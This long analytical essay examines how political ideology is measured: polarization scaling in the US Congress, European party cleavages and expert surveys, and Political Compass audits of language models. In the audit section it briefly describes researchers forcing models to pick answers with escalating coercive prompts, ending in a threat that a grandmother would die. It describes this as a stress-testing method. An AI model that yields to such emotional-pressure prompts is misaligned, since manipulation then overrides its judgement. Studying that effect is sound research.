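A better defence is that the growing distance between the parties doesn't depend on DW-NOMINATE's assumption that members drift in straight lines. Voteview's *An Update on House and Senate Polarization* starts from maps made separately for each House since 1937, with the first axis always running from −1 to 1. Republicans still move to the right, and the two wings of the Democratic Party still converge.

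The estimated gap between the parties could still depend partly on what Congress votes about. Clinton and colleagues simulated a House of 100 members in which every Democrat was to the left of every Republican and no member's position changed. When the midpoints of the bills were spread across the whole axis, members of different parties sometimes voted together. As the midpoints moved closer to the centre, more votes split the House exactly by party, and the estimated gap grew. Something like this may have happened in Congress, because the Congresses of the 1930s created large new programmes, while recent ones have mostly adjusted existing programmes. In the simulations, though, changing the members' views had a larger effect than changing the bills.

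### One axis or fifteen

By 2013–14 one axis was enough to predict nearly every vote. *Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, 2014) shows that one axis can predict votes this well even if members' opinions on race, taxes, abortion and everything else have not merged into a single ideology.

Researchers simulated legislatures of 101 members with opinions on one to twenty issues. Within each party, a member's opinion on one issue was unrelated to their opinions on the others. When the parties did not differ, the method of fitting axes to votes worked well, and one axis fitted the votes as closely as it fits those of the real Senate only if there were no more than about three issues. The researchers then moved the parties apart on one to four of the issues. With a gap of three standard deviations, one axis typically fitted as well as in the real Senate even when there were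 fifteen issues. The Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the war, had a gap of about three or four standard deviations.

To see why, suppose the parties are equal in size and three standard deviations apart on four of fifteen issues. The variance is 10 along the line that joins the two party averages and 1 in each of the fourteen directions perpendicular to it. The leading axis then accounts for 42% of the total variance and every other direction for about 4%, so each of the others looks too small to keep, although together they account for most of the variance.

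Scaling each party separately removes the gap between the parties, and it recovered the number of issues much better in the simulations. When Aldrich and colleagues did this for the Senate from 1945 to 2010, they found no trend towards a single axis. The record looked more like a simulation with five issues and growing polarisation than one with a single issue.

This isn't conclusive, because party leaders may influence which internal disagreements reach a vote. Aldrich and colleagues also accept that one or two axes predict a great deal, and that members are consistent even in how they differ from their own party, which party loyalty alone wouldn't explain. But their argument casts doubt on the usual account of civil rights. The full voting record looks the same under two explanations. Members' views on race and redistribution may have become connected, as Voteview suggests, or the parties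 may have taken opposite sides on both. In the second case, knowing a Democrat's views on race might still do little to predict how that Democrat differs from other Democrats on taxes.

Some disagreements within a party show up as errors in NOMINATE's predictions. Voteview has listed votes on which four Democrats from the party's left, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, all voted in a way that NOMINATE gave less than a 40% chance. A likely reason is that NOMINATE treats a nay the same whether the member thinks the bill does too little or too much.

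### Movement, rotation and replacement in Congress

During the twentieth century, the direction of support for civil rights on NOMINATE's map turned about half a circle, so the issue did more than appear on the second axis and then join the first. In 1922 support was on the right, because Republicans voted for the anti-lynching bill and Democrats against it. In 1937 the main split was between southern Democrats and nearly everyone else, so support lay mostly along the second axis. By the end of the century it was on the left.

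This was a large rotation. Economics and civil rights together can describe every stage of it, but being on the right went with different opinions in 1922 than in 2006. The first axis separates the parties at both dates, so the scores don't show the reversal, and an analyst needs to read the bills to notice it.

Civil rights became a major issue after 1937 but did not strictly replace the existing main axis, because economics remained the main disagreement. The years before the Civil War come closer to a replacement. Everson and colleagues report that two axes were no longer enough to describe voting in the early and middle 1850s, when Poole and Rosenthal called it chaotic. Slavery had already been the subject of the second axis, so much of what followed would have looked like a rotation towards that axis to someone who had tracked both, but like a replacement to someone who had tracked only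 the economic one.

The liberal shift in the civil rights debate was movement along a fixed axis, which researchers could detect only after they added anchors. The widening gap between the parties since the 1970s is probably mostly the same kind of movement, although the choice of bills may have contributed.

Bateman and colleagues set the anchors using knowledge of the legislation, not a statistical test. They needed to know which votes concerned civil rights, which laws continued earlier ones, and which way each bill would have moved policy. These judgments were sometimes uncertain. For example, between the 1975 and 1982 renewals of the Voting Rights Act, the Supreme Court ruled in *Mobile v. Bolden* that the Fifteenth Amendment banned only electoral arrangements designed to discriminate. The ruling changed the starting point for the 1982 vote by an unknown amount.

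The anchors are weakest for the 1930s and 1940s, when Democratic leaders kept race off the agenda as far as they could to hold their coalition together. The most important part of the rotation therefore has the least evidence, because civil rights shifted in those years from dividing the parties to dividing the Democrats.

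## Western Europe: from class and religion to immigration and European integration

The same two American parties lasted through the conflict over civil rights. In Western Europe, where many countries have proportional elections, a new disagreement can also bring new parties into parliament. Immigration and European integration have brought in new parties in several countries, but researchers disagree about whether the two issues rotated an old axis or created a new one.

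### Class and religion

In 1967 Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced Europe's party systems to four long-lasting conflicts, which they called cleavages. In their account, as summarised in *Bringing Rokkan into the twenty-first century* (Crulli and Emanuele, 2025), the building of national states set outlying regions against the centre and the church against the state. The Industrial Revolution then set the countryside against the towns, and workers against employers. Under the definition the paper adopts, a cleavage needs a social division, a shared identity on each side, and parties that represent the two sides.

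Kriesi, Grande and colleagues (2006), in *Globalization and the transformation of the national political space*, say that in most countries these four conflicts came down to two: class, which divided people over the economy, and religion, which divided them over culture. Parties offered voters "historically given 'packages'" of programmes and outlooks (Lipset and Rokkan, quoted in *Political Parties and the Structure of Political Conflict*). Converse explained most constraint in much the same way, but in Europe churches and trade unions also tied voters to the parties that offered the packages.

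Class and religion never determined votes as closely as this might suggest. *Cleavage theory meets Europe's crises* (Hooghe and Marks, 2017) cites a study of fifteen democracies in which occupation explained 4.9% of the variance in party choice in the median country, and religion 8.0%. About a third of British manual workers voted Liberal or Conservative in the 1950s and 1960s. In the median of fourteen countries, the share of variance in left-wing voting explained by social structure fell from about 20% in the 1960s to about 12% in the 1980s. People can argue about taxes and welfare as much as before even if manual workers no longer cluster on one side, so this decline doesn't mean that the economic axis was disappearing.

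### Two accounts of what came next

Kriesi and colleagues think that new conflicts have twice joined the existing cultural axis and changed what it was about. In their account, movements for causes such as peace and gender equality began in the late 1960s to turn an axis mainly about religion into one about cultural liberalism and traditional values. Globalisation then created a conflict between people who gained from open borders and people who lost, and the axis came to be about immigration and European integration. They expected the number of axes to stay at two because established parties would adapt to the new issues.

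Hooghe and Marks think that a new "transnational" divide arose and that established parties could not adapt to it. They argue that activists, leaders and old reputations keep a party from changing its positions, so voters who care about a new conflict have to find new parties. In their account, green parties are at the GAL (green, alternative, libertarian) end of the divide and radical right parties are at the TAN (tradition, authority, nation) end.

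Kriesi and colleagues describe a rotation, in which economics and culture are still the two dimensions of disagreement, but the main line of disagreement turns towards culture. Hooghe and Marks describe something closer to replacement, because positions on the new divide do not follow from positions on the old ones. However, they call the result "accretion", in which new conflicts are added on top of old ones, and they don't claim that the new divide has pushed out class. It would therefore be a replacement in the strict sense only where the new divide has become the largest.

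The two accounts make different predictions about how often parties that agree about welfare, church schools and abortion disagree sharply about immigration. If this is rare, a party's positions on the old issues predict its view of immigration, and the change is a rotation of the old axes. If it is common, immigration adds a dimension that the old axes don't cover. Testing this requires data on both old and new issues for the same parties at the same date.

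Counting the axes isn't enough to tell whether they have changed. If a religious axis faded while an unrelated axis about immigration appeared, an analyst could find two axes both before and after. The rise of new parties isn't conclusive evidence of a new axis either, since a new party can take an extreme position on an existing one. A new axis can also appear without new parties, because established parties can move along it.

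### Newspaper coverage in six countries

Kriesi and colleagues tested their account on election campaigns in Austria, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. In each country they studied one election from the 1970s and three from the 1990s and early 2000s, using a quality newspaper and a tabloid from the two months before each vote. Coders reduced the sentences at the top of each article to a party, an issue, and a score from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). The researchers then sorted 200 or more issues into twelve categories and drew maps that placed parties close to the issues they supported. Issues that a party frequently talked about had more influence on the map.

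Such maps can be rotated freely, so the researchers turned each one until "welfare" and "economic liberalism" lay on a horizontal line. Whatever else divided the parties then showed up vertically.

Two axes were enough to describe political disagreement in every country in both periods, but the meaning of the vertical axis changed. In Germany in 1976, it ran from cultural liberalism to support for a strong army and tight budgets. By 1994–2002, restrictive immigration policy had replaced the army and budgets at the second end. In the Netherlands, the axis first ran from cultural liberalism to support for the army, and later from cultural liberalism and European integration to restrictive immigration policy. In the 1970s, economic issues were more prominent than cultural ones in Austria, Britain and France, but by about 2000 they clearly dominated only in France. This is consistent with the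 main line of disagreement turning towards culture.

The evidence for rotation is weaker than it seems, though. The German, Austrian and British maps for the 1970s have only three parties each, and any three points fit on a flat surface. Immigration was also absent from the debate then, so nobody can check whether the 1970s cultural axis would have predicted the parties' views on it.

Cultural liberalism connects the two periods because it is at one end of the vertical axis in both. But this category includes abortion, gender equality, peace, cultural diversity and opposition to racism. A party that accepted abortion and gender equality but rejected cultural diversity would get a middling score, which would not show the kind of disagreement that might reveal a new axis. Kriesi and colleagues say that the results depend crucially on how they grouped the issues.

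### What experts have recorded since 1999

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks political scientists, rather than using newspapers, to place the parties in their country on numbered scales. Broad scales cover economic left–right and GAL–TAN, and narrower ones cover issues such as European integration. The survey began in 1999. In its seventh wave, in late 2024, 609 experts placed 279 parties in 31 countries (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*).

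Hooghe and Marks used the earlier waves to test whether parties adapt, following 215 parties in 24 countries on a seven-point scale of support for European integration. Between one wave and the next, 90.1% moved by less than a point, and over four waves only 20.0% moved by more than a point. Meanwhile, the average combined vote share of the social democratic, Christian democratic, conservative and liberal parties fell from 75% in the first national election after 2000 to 64% in the last one before 2017.

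A party system's leading axis can change in this way even if no party moves. Suppose two mainstream parties are 1.5 points either side of the centre on economics and agree about immigration. Two new parties are 3 points either side of the centre on immigration and in the middle on economics. If the new parties share 5% of the vote, the variance of party positions, weighted by vote share, is 2.1 on economics and 0.45 on immigration. If they share 25%, it is 1.7 on economics and 2.25 on immigration, so immigration becomes the leading axis.

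In the survey, the correlation across all parties between positions on European integration and on immigration rose from 0.31 in 2014 to 0.51 in 2019 and 0.53 in 2024. The correlation between European integration and economic left–right positions, which had begun to fall after 2002, kept falling and was effectively zero by 2024. Most of the recent rise in the correlation with immigration happened before 2019, and Rovny and colleagues suggest that the new structure may last. The link between the two issues is still quite loose, since a party's position on immigration accounted for 28% of the variance in positions on Europe in 2024, up from about 10% in 2014.

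Hooghe and Marks found that positions on immigration and European integration were much more closely correlated among green and radical right parties (0.82 in 2014) than among mainstream parties (0.33). They take this as a sign that the newer parties see the two issues as one. Some of the difference arises because mainstream parties' positions varied less than 0.4 times as much as the newer parties' did, relative to their averages. A spread that narrow would reduce a correlation of 0.82 to about 0.5 even if the underlying relationship were the same. The correlation for all parties in 2014 is lower than for either group, probably because it includes radical left parties, which tend to reject European integration without strongly opposing immigration.

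The near-zero correlation with economics may hide a curved relationship. Several studies that Kriesi and colleagues cite found that support for European integration was highest in the middle of the left–right scale and low at both ends, a pattern that a correlation would miss because it detects only straight-line relationships. *A new divide?* (Jackson and Jolly, 2021) found "no simple relationship" between the economic and transnational dimensions in many countries. The transnational dimension still matters to voters. In data from the 2019 European elections, the paper found that it improved predictions of vote choice at least as much as economic left–right did.

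So a single economic axis is no longer enough. These correlations can't distinguish rotation from replacement, though, because they leave out the older cultural questions about religion and the family. Hooghe and Marks report that positions on GAL–TAN were strongly associated with support for Europe from the start, which is evidence for rotation. But the N in TAN stands for "nation", so the scale partly measures the new conflict by definition.

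The answer probably also varies by region. In Southern Europe the euro crisis mostly strengthened conflict over economics and helped the radical left, so the old economic axis describes what happened there better than it does in the north.

### Old scales with new content

Scores on broad scales such as GAL–TAN can mislead if experts' idea of the scale changes. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the TAN end, a party is at 8 on immigration and at 4 on religion and the family. An expert in 1999 who gives immigration a quarter of the weight would place the party at 5. An expert in 2024 who gives it three-quarters would place the party at 7. The party's score would rise by two points even though its policies had not changed. Readers cannot tell from the published scores alone whether the party moved or the experts weighted immigration more heavily.

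Experts can also make the opposite mistake by recording a party's long-standing principles and discounting its recent attempts to change, a possibility Hooghe and Marks consider. This would make parties look more rigid than they are. Party manifestos do show more change than expert scores. Voters' placements of the parties are about as stable as the experts', but voters also rely on reputations, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the expert scores are right.

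Labels can go out of date in the same way. Rovny and colleagues call the French Rassemblement National "radical right" although its economic positions are vaguely centre-left. Spain's Vox and Germany's AfD, by contrast, are on the economic right. They admit that the "rightness" of the radical-right family is questionable and that its position on GAL–TAN is much clearer. A German party founded by Sahra Wagenknecht combines far-left economics with far-right positions on culture. Averaging the two positions would put the party near the centre, even though almost none of its policies are centrist.

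Narrow questions help, because experts are less likely to change their idea of "immigration policy" than of "tradition, authority and nation". But researchers can only write narrow questions about an issue once they know it matters. The Chapel Hill survey had no immigration question until 2006, so it cannot show how immigration related to European integration in 1999.

In 2024 the survey added two questions about limits on executive power and the independence of judges. Support for such checks correlates with support for European integration at 0.55 in the west and 0.73 in the east. Rovny and colleagues conclude that conflict over democratic institutions has become part of the transnational divide. They may be right, but we can't tell from one wave of data whether the connection is new. Researchers also check language models' estimates of party positions against the survey, so drift in its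 scales would affect how accurate the models appear.

### Ideologies that emerge from citizens' answers

Draca and Schwarz (2018), in *How Polarised are Citizens?*, started from citizens and did not name any axes in advance. They took 29 questions that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had asked 82,338 people in 17 countries between 1989 and 2010. Their method, latent Dirichlet allocation, comes from text analysis, where it finds topics in documents. Here the opinions take the place of words and the topics are ideological types:

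$$P(\text{opinion } q\mid\text{person } i)=\sum_t\theta_{it}\,\beta_{tq}$$

In this formula, $\theta_{it}$ is the share of type $t$ in person $i$'s outlook, and $\beta_{tq}$ is the probability that type $t$ produces opinion $q$. Someone might be 70% one type and 30% another. The shares correspond roughly to positions in the factor equation, and the $\beta$ values to loadings.

When Draca and Schwarz's method sorts people into two types, it splits them into left and right, mainly over social issues such as abortion and homosexuality. When it allows a third type, that type consists of people with little confidence in parliament, the civil service, the press and large companies, rather than people whose views fall between left and right. With four types, which fitted best in two of the three survey waves, both left and right divide into people who broadly trust institutions ("centrists") and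 people who don't ("anarchists", though the label doesn't imply support for anarchism).

The choice of questions is unlikely to have produced the confidence dimension, even though at least nine of the 29 questions are about confidence in some institution and only three are about economics. Draca and Schwarz found the same basic structure when they removed several of the confidence questions at a time, and a different survey, the European Social Survey, gave similar types. A survey with more economic questions might still have found an economic division as well.

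They estimated the types separately for each wave, so the structure could have changed, but it hardly did. Each type's opinions in the first wave had a correlation of between 0.93 and 0.99 with those of the matching type in later waves. This stability is impressive even compared with the correlations between different types in the same wave, which can be as high as 0.52, partly because people of most types agree on things such as bribery being wrong. A separate analysis of the 2017–2020 wave, which lacked several countries, gave similar results.

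The mix of types changed mostly in the United States, where the two anarchist types grew from about 30% to 50% of the total between 1989–1993 and 2005–2009. It was stable in most of the other countries. The structure did not change, though left–right maps left out one of its main divisions. People with a 50% share of either anarchist type were 38% more likely than average to vote for a populist party, after allowing for where they placed themselves on the left–right scale.

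These results do not fit well with Hooghe and Marks's statement that voters changed and mainstream parties did not. Distrustful voters were already numerous around 1990, before most of the parties that later attracted them grew large. One explanation is that many people's opinions stayed the same but started to affect their votes. For example, the share of Europeans who named immigration as one of their country's two most important issues rose from 15% in spring 2014 to 28% in spring 2016, too fast for a change in basic values.

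Crulli and Emanuele asked people in seven Western European countries about eight conflicts, four from Lipset and Rokkan's list and four newer ones. They assessed whether each one divides society, gives people a shared identity, and has parties to represent it. Class ranked as the most important conflict and the one people identified with most strongly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that immigration has replaced class.

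Three of the newer conflicts, over nationalism, LGBTQ+ rights and the environment, overlapped so much that Crulli and Emanuele treat them as one cleavage. The overlap between nationalism and LGBTQ+ rights supports Kriesi and colleagues' account, because it connects immigration to the moral questions that were already part of the cultural axis. But the conflict between skilled and unskilled workers, which represents globalisation's economic winners and losers, was separate from the other three. That counts against both accounts, since each expects cultural and economic reactions to open borders to go together. The survey covers only one date, so it can't show whether they went together earlier.

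Trade would be a good test because the theory includes it and it concerns both economics and national sovereignty. Yet Polk and Rosen (2024) point out that studies of the transnational divide had measured it only through immigration and European integration. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Political Party Competition and the Transnational Cleavage in Europe* (2024) describes a project that will ask experts detailed questions about parties' positions on trade, immigration, the environment and gender. If parties' positions on trade follow their positions on economics, the "transnational" axis covers less than its name suggests.

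## Political-compass tests of language models

The Political Compass Test, an online quiz for people who want to know where they stand politically, also includes questions about trade. Researchers now often use the test to measure the politics of language models.

The quiz has 62 one-sentence propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "All authority should be questioned". For each one, the respondent chooses strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The result is a point on a chart. The horizontal axis runs from left to right on economics, and the vertical axis runs from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. Both axes go from −10 to +10.

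The political journalist Wayne Brittenden created The Political Compass, a website that dates its quiz to 2001. According to the site, a single left–right line works for economics but not for social attitudes. Its example is France's National Front, which people call "far right" although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the Socialist Party's.

Otjes and Louwerse (2014), in *Spatial models in voting advice applications*, examined election quizzes that used the same two-dimensional model in many countries, and found that the model did not fit important differences between their party systems. This gives reason to doubt the Political Compass's claim that its quiz also suits all democracies.

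### From 62 answers to one point

The site keeps its scoring formula secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out. They filled in the quiz at random 372 times, recorded the coordinates that came back, and fitted a linear model to most of them. On the 50 results they had held back, its typical error was about 0.003 points. The score on each axis is a simple sum:

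$$C=c_0+\sum_q w_q(a_q)$$

Here $a_q$ is the answer to proposition $q$, $w_q(a_q)$ is the number of points that answer adds, and $c_0$ is a constant. Eighteen propositions count only towards the economic axis, 43 count only towards the social axis, and one, about monopolies, counts towards neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47.

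To audit a model, researchers send it each proposition with the four options, usually with an instruction to reply with only one option. They then enter the answers on the site or apply a reconstructed formula. A model may answer differently each time, so careful researchers repeat the quiz and average the results. Debevc and colleagues instead use the probability that the model assigns to each option. If a model gives "agree" 70% and "disagree" 30%, they weight the points for each answer by those probabilities.

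### What the 2026 audits found

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the quiz ten times each, along with two similar quizzes called SapplyValues and 8Values. The abstract reports that 96.3% of the models fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart, but the detailed results give 96.154%, or 25 out of 26. The exception, Cohere's Command R, fell just inside the authoritarian left. When seven more models from a second experiment are included, 31 out of 33, or 94%, fall in the libertarian left.

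The models in that quarter are not all close together:

| Model | Economic | Social | Typical distance of a run from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −5.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.2 | −4.1 | 0.3 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −1.9 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 | 0.5 |

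In the second experiment, Sakhawat and colleagues introduced the propositions in ten ways, such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "Give your verdict on the following proposition". Differences between the seven models explained 90% to 98% of the variance in scores, depending on the axis, and the wording explained less than 2%.

Bućan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They gave seven models a 70-question quiz in the style of 8Values, using twelve personas such as a moderate economic left-winger and a hardline social authoritarian. Each persona was a paragraph describing the beliefs the model should adopt. Personas explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the axis from progress to tradition, while differences between models explained less than 3% on either.

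These results are compatible, because each factor's share of the variance depends on what the researchers chose to vary. Suppose two models always differ by 3 points. If rewording the question moves both by half a point, the difference between the models accounts for 97% of the variance. If personas move both by 16 points, the same difference accounts for about 3%. The 97% figure is more relevant to someone who uses a model without customizing it, and the 3% figure to a company that writes its own instructions.

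Personas can move a model across most of the chart. In the experiments by Debevc and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 on economics by default, −7.4 as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire.

In Bućan and colleagues' data, the strongest right-wing persona moved models by 52 points on average (on scales from 0 to 100), and the strongest left-wing one moved them by 38. Most models started on the left, so they had further to move right, and the larger shift does not necessarily mean that they move right more readily. They still ended up slightly closer to the left-wing extreme under the left-wing persona than to the right-wing extreme under the right-wing one. A stronger persona also did not always produce more movement. Five of the seven models scored less left-wing on economics as a revolutionary than they did with the left-wing persona one step milder.

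Debevc and colleagues studied how much test conditions affect the results of the political-compass test. They gave it to eight Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages and sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order. The larger models mostly leaned libertarian-left. Changing the language often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and there was no simple divide between widely spoken languages and smaller ones such as Slovenian.

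Critics of these audits object that the answers are unstable, the zero point is arbitrary, and the axes may not keep their meaning over time.

### Unstable answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues wrote the founding critique of these tests, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found twelve papers that used the Political Compass Test on language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force the model to pick an option. Without such a prompt, three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers among all ten models was 76%. Most of the invalid answers they examined included a statement that an AI has no personal opinions, and many presented arguments for both sides.

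The researchers then tried increasingly forceful prompts, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Some models complied more and others less, while GPT-4 hardly ever complied.

Rewording the question also changed the results. For 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. Its position on the compass ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Asking for a blog post or a comment at a town hall meeting, instead of a multiple-choice answer, reversed the usual answer to 19 propositions, always from agreement to disagreement.

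A habit of disagreeing skews the social score because the social propositions are unbalanced. Agreement moves the score in one direction on 31 of them and in the other on 12. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a respondent who strongly disagrees with everything scores zero on the economic axis but lands 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis. They label this an authoritarian bias, which is probably a mistake, since most of the social propositions express authoritarian views and disagreeing with them all should produce a libertarian score.

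So a readiness to disagree with blunt statements could explain part of the libertarian lean in audits, but it can't explain all of it. When Debevc and colleagues gave equal weight to the two groups of propositions, Gemma 3 27B still took the libertarian side 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that ignores the propositions' content.

Debevc and colleagues cite later studies by Faulborn and colleagues (2025) and Kamal and colleagues (2025) as further evidence that results depend on how researchers ask the questions. Sakhawat and colleagues tested newer models with ten wordings taken from Röttger and colleagues and found little effect, so newer models seem steadier under light rewording. But they always required the models to choose a single option, so they did not test the larger change from multiple choice to free text.

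Instability is the easiest of the three problems to deal with, because researchers can vary the format, average the results and report the spread. Instability does not change the conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro is further left than Granite, but it could easily reverse the order of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are 0.4 points apart. But averaging does not show which format is closest to how people use a model, and Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations researchers are worried about.

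### An arbitrary centre

A score of −4 is 4 points below a zero that the site's makers chose. Debevc and colleagues point out that there is no reason to think zero is the average opinion of any public. The Political Compass rejects suggestions to adjust its scales to "prevailing political winds". This keeps the scores consistent, but a model can be well to the left of zero without being to the left of most voters, or the reverse.

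The scale is also hard to interpret without human results for comparison. Röttger and colleagues use the site's own placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5's two most distant results were only about 3 points apart on a 20-point scale, but the site placed the two candidates even closer together.

A score near zero is not good evidence of moderation either, because answering at random also gives one on average. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, scored near zero under every persona, so a reader who saw only its coordinates might take it for a committed centrist. Its answers pointed towards the assigned position 50% of the time, exactly the rate expected by chance.

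When told to be a centrist, Gemma 3 27B mostly gave milder versions of the same opinions. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of the economic propositions, down from 61% by default, but it still took the left-wing side on 64% of them, compared with 71% by default.

If a test has a neutral option, a model that declines to take sides can land on the same point as one whose left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out. In Bućan and colleagues' quiz, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose the neutral option 82% of the time by default and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6% of the time.

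Giving the quiz to a representative sample of voters would fix much of this. Researchers could then report how far a model is from the median voter in a given country and year, instead of from zero.

### The same answer on a different side

The third problem is that the link between a proposition and a political side can change, and a sample of voters from one year would not help with that.

Proposition 16 is "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade." When the quiz appeared, most Republican leaders favoured free trade, and much of the American opposition to it came from trade unions and the left. Donald Trump has since made tariffs a central Republican policy.

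Suppose a quiz counts agreement with a proposition as left-wing, and an electorate has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing voters. In 2001, 70% of the left and 40% of the right agree with the proposition. By 2026 the two figures have swapped, so the chance that someone who agrees is on the left has fallen from 64% to 36%. The quiz still moves anyone who agrees to the left by the same amount. In factor analysis terms, the proposition's loading on the left-right axis has changed sign, but the quiz still gives it the same weight.

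A model that imitates a typical Republican voter well in both years would move about 1.1 points to the left on the chart if its answer on protectionism changed from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and its other 61 answers stayed the same. A model that kept giving the 2001 answers would stay at the same coordinates but become less typical of Republican voters.

A single proposition can distort the results only to a limited extent, because the most heavily weighted one moves the economic score by 1.4 points. Changes in several propositions could add up or partly cancel out. Debevc and colleagues describe the quiz as a static framework because they know of no substantial revision since 2001, and they warn that people may now agree on propositions that once divided them.

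The quiz also barely covers some newer disagreements. One proposition is about whether first-generation immigrants can fully integrate, but none is about how many immigrants a country should admit, European integration, or transgender rights. Two models could give opposite answers on all three subjects and still have identical coordinates, like the two voters in the constructed electorate.

A defender of the quiz could reply that its axes are definitions. The Political Compass describes left and right as "essentially a measure of economics". If left means more state control of the economy, then a Republican who comes to favour tariffs has moved left, just as the National Front could be to the left of the Socialists. This position is consistent, but it means that the score no longer shows which side of politics a model resembles, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether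 a model is biased.

The test's own site says that mainstream parties have largely accepted the same economic orthodoxy and now differ more over identity, and it concludes that its social scale is "more crucial than ever". This account describes something like a rotation, in which the main line of disagreement has turned away from the economic axis. An audit that treats the two axes the same way every year would miss this change.

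### Comparing scores from different years

Published scores could show that OpenAI's models moved left, moved right or stayed where they were on the economic axis between 2023 and 2026, depending on which earlier paper is used for comparison. Röttger and colleagues collected the scores that different papers reported for versions of GPT-3.5 in 2023 and early 2024. These were roughly −7, −6, −5, −4, −3 and 0, and +2 when the quiz was in Bangla. GPT-5 scored −5.4 in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues.

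Using the same procedure in both years would remove that problem, but a change in the total score would still have several possible explanations, which the score alone cannot distinguish. The developer may have trained the newer model in a way that changed its opinions, which would be movement. The newer model may take the same side as before on every proposition but choose "strongly" more often, which would push its score away from the centre. Or a word such as "protectionism" may have appeared in different contexts in the newer model's training text, so that the model interprets a proposition containing it differently.

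Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, and test it again years later in exactly the same state. This makes it a better fixed reference point than any voter or senator. If the archived model gets a different score in 2026, the procedure must have changed, and if it gets the same score, a difference in a newer model's score comes from that model's answers. Commercial models are less useful for this because companies update and withdraw them, which is why Bućan and colleagues describe their own results as a dated snapshot.

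An archived model can't show whether voters have changed what they associate with a proposition. To learn that, researchers would need people to take the quiz on both dates.

### Whether models' answers fit the two axes

The quiz adds up 18 answers to get an economic score. This makes sense if people who give a left-wing answer to one question tend to give left-wing answers to the others. Even among people, this isn't always true. Jonathan Wheatley found that the items on the economic scale of an online political quiz were "barely coherent at all" among users who were younger, less educated or, especially, less interested in politics.

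None of the 2026 audits fits new axes to many language models' answers, which would be the counterpart of the direct test suggested earlier for the World Values Survey map. But some of their results bear on the question.

Sakhawat and colleagues report a correlation of zero between the two axes of the Political Compass. However, their significance levels fit a sample of about 70 scores, which is what the seven models in their rewording experiment would produce with ten wordings each. The average positions they list for the 26 models in their main experiment have a correlation of about 0.65, or 0.84 without Grok 4, which is far from the others. One diagonal line, from the centre towards the libertarian left, accounts for 83% of the differences among the 26 models.

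So for these models, a second coordinate adds little to the first. But the diagonal may not represent an ideology, because if nearly all models lean the same way, those that answer more strongly or more consistently will be further out on both axes. Debevc and colleagues found that larger models took the libertarian-left side more consistently than smaller ones from the same family, so a model's position on the line may partly reflect its capability.

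Economic scores on the three quizzes correlate at 0.91 or more, but scores on authority match much less closely. The social axis of the Political Compass correlates at 0.72 with progressive values on SapplyValues and at only 0.03 with authority on the same quiz. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that this axis reflects culture rather than authority.

Their own results don't quite support this. The same axis correlates at 0.74 with the 8Values authority score, while the authority scores from SapplyValues and 8Values correlate at −0.19 with each other. They also compared two Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Both became more progressive on SapplyValues, by 2.2 and 5.9 points, yet more authoritarian on the Political Compass. If the compass axis measured progressive values, the models should have moved towards its libertarian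 end. It seems safer to conclude that the quizzes do not share a definition of authority that works for language models.

Personas show which opinions go together within one model. Bućan and colleagues found that a persona with only economic views also changed a model's social answers, with left-wing economics leading to progressive answers and right-wing economics to traditional ones. When they asked for an unusual combination, such as left-wing economics with traditional social views, models still tended to drift towards the usual ones. Different companies' models also responded alike. Under the strongest authoritarian persona, all seven models shifted in the same direction on about three-quarters of the 70 questions.

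So human axes are a reasonable way to describe a model that is imitating someone, but, as with the World Values Survey map, they don't necessarily describe how models differ in their default answers.

Models performed worst when asked to answer as the authoritarian left. Excluding the smallest model, Debevc and colleagues found that 74% of economic answers were left-wing, as requested, but only 48% of social answers were authoritarian. Refusals can't explain this, because the models almost always answered. One Gemma model, speaking as an authoritarian left-winger, rejected racial superiority in the name of socialist equality. Another favored rehabilitation over punishment, arguing that poverty causes crime.

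These may be failures of role-play, or the quiz's social axis may describe some authoritarians poorly. The quiz measures authoritarianism partly through religion, race, sexual morality and the treatment of criminals, and a communist official could demand total obedience to the party while rejecting the conservative view on most of those. If the second explanation is right, the models played the part reasonably well. Debevc and colleagues also mention a mismatch with the quiz's coding as a possible explanation, but their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

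### Comparing models at one date

Most of these problems concern what a score means or how it compares with scores from other years. Bućan and colleagues defend a more limited use, in which researchers give several models the same questions under the same conditions and look only at the differences between their scores. If two models take the quiz in the same week, in the same language and format, the location of zero and the changing politics of tariffs affect both equally, so any difference between their scores reflects a difference between their answers.

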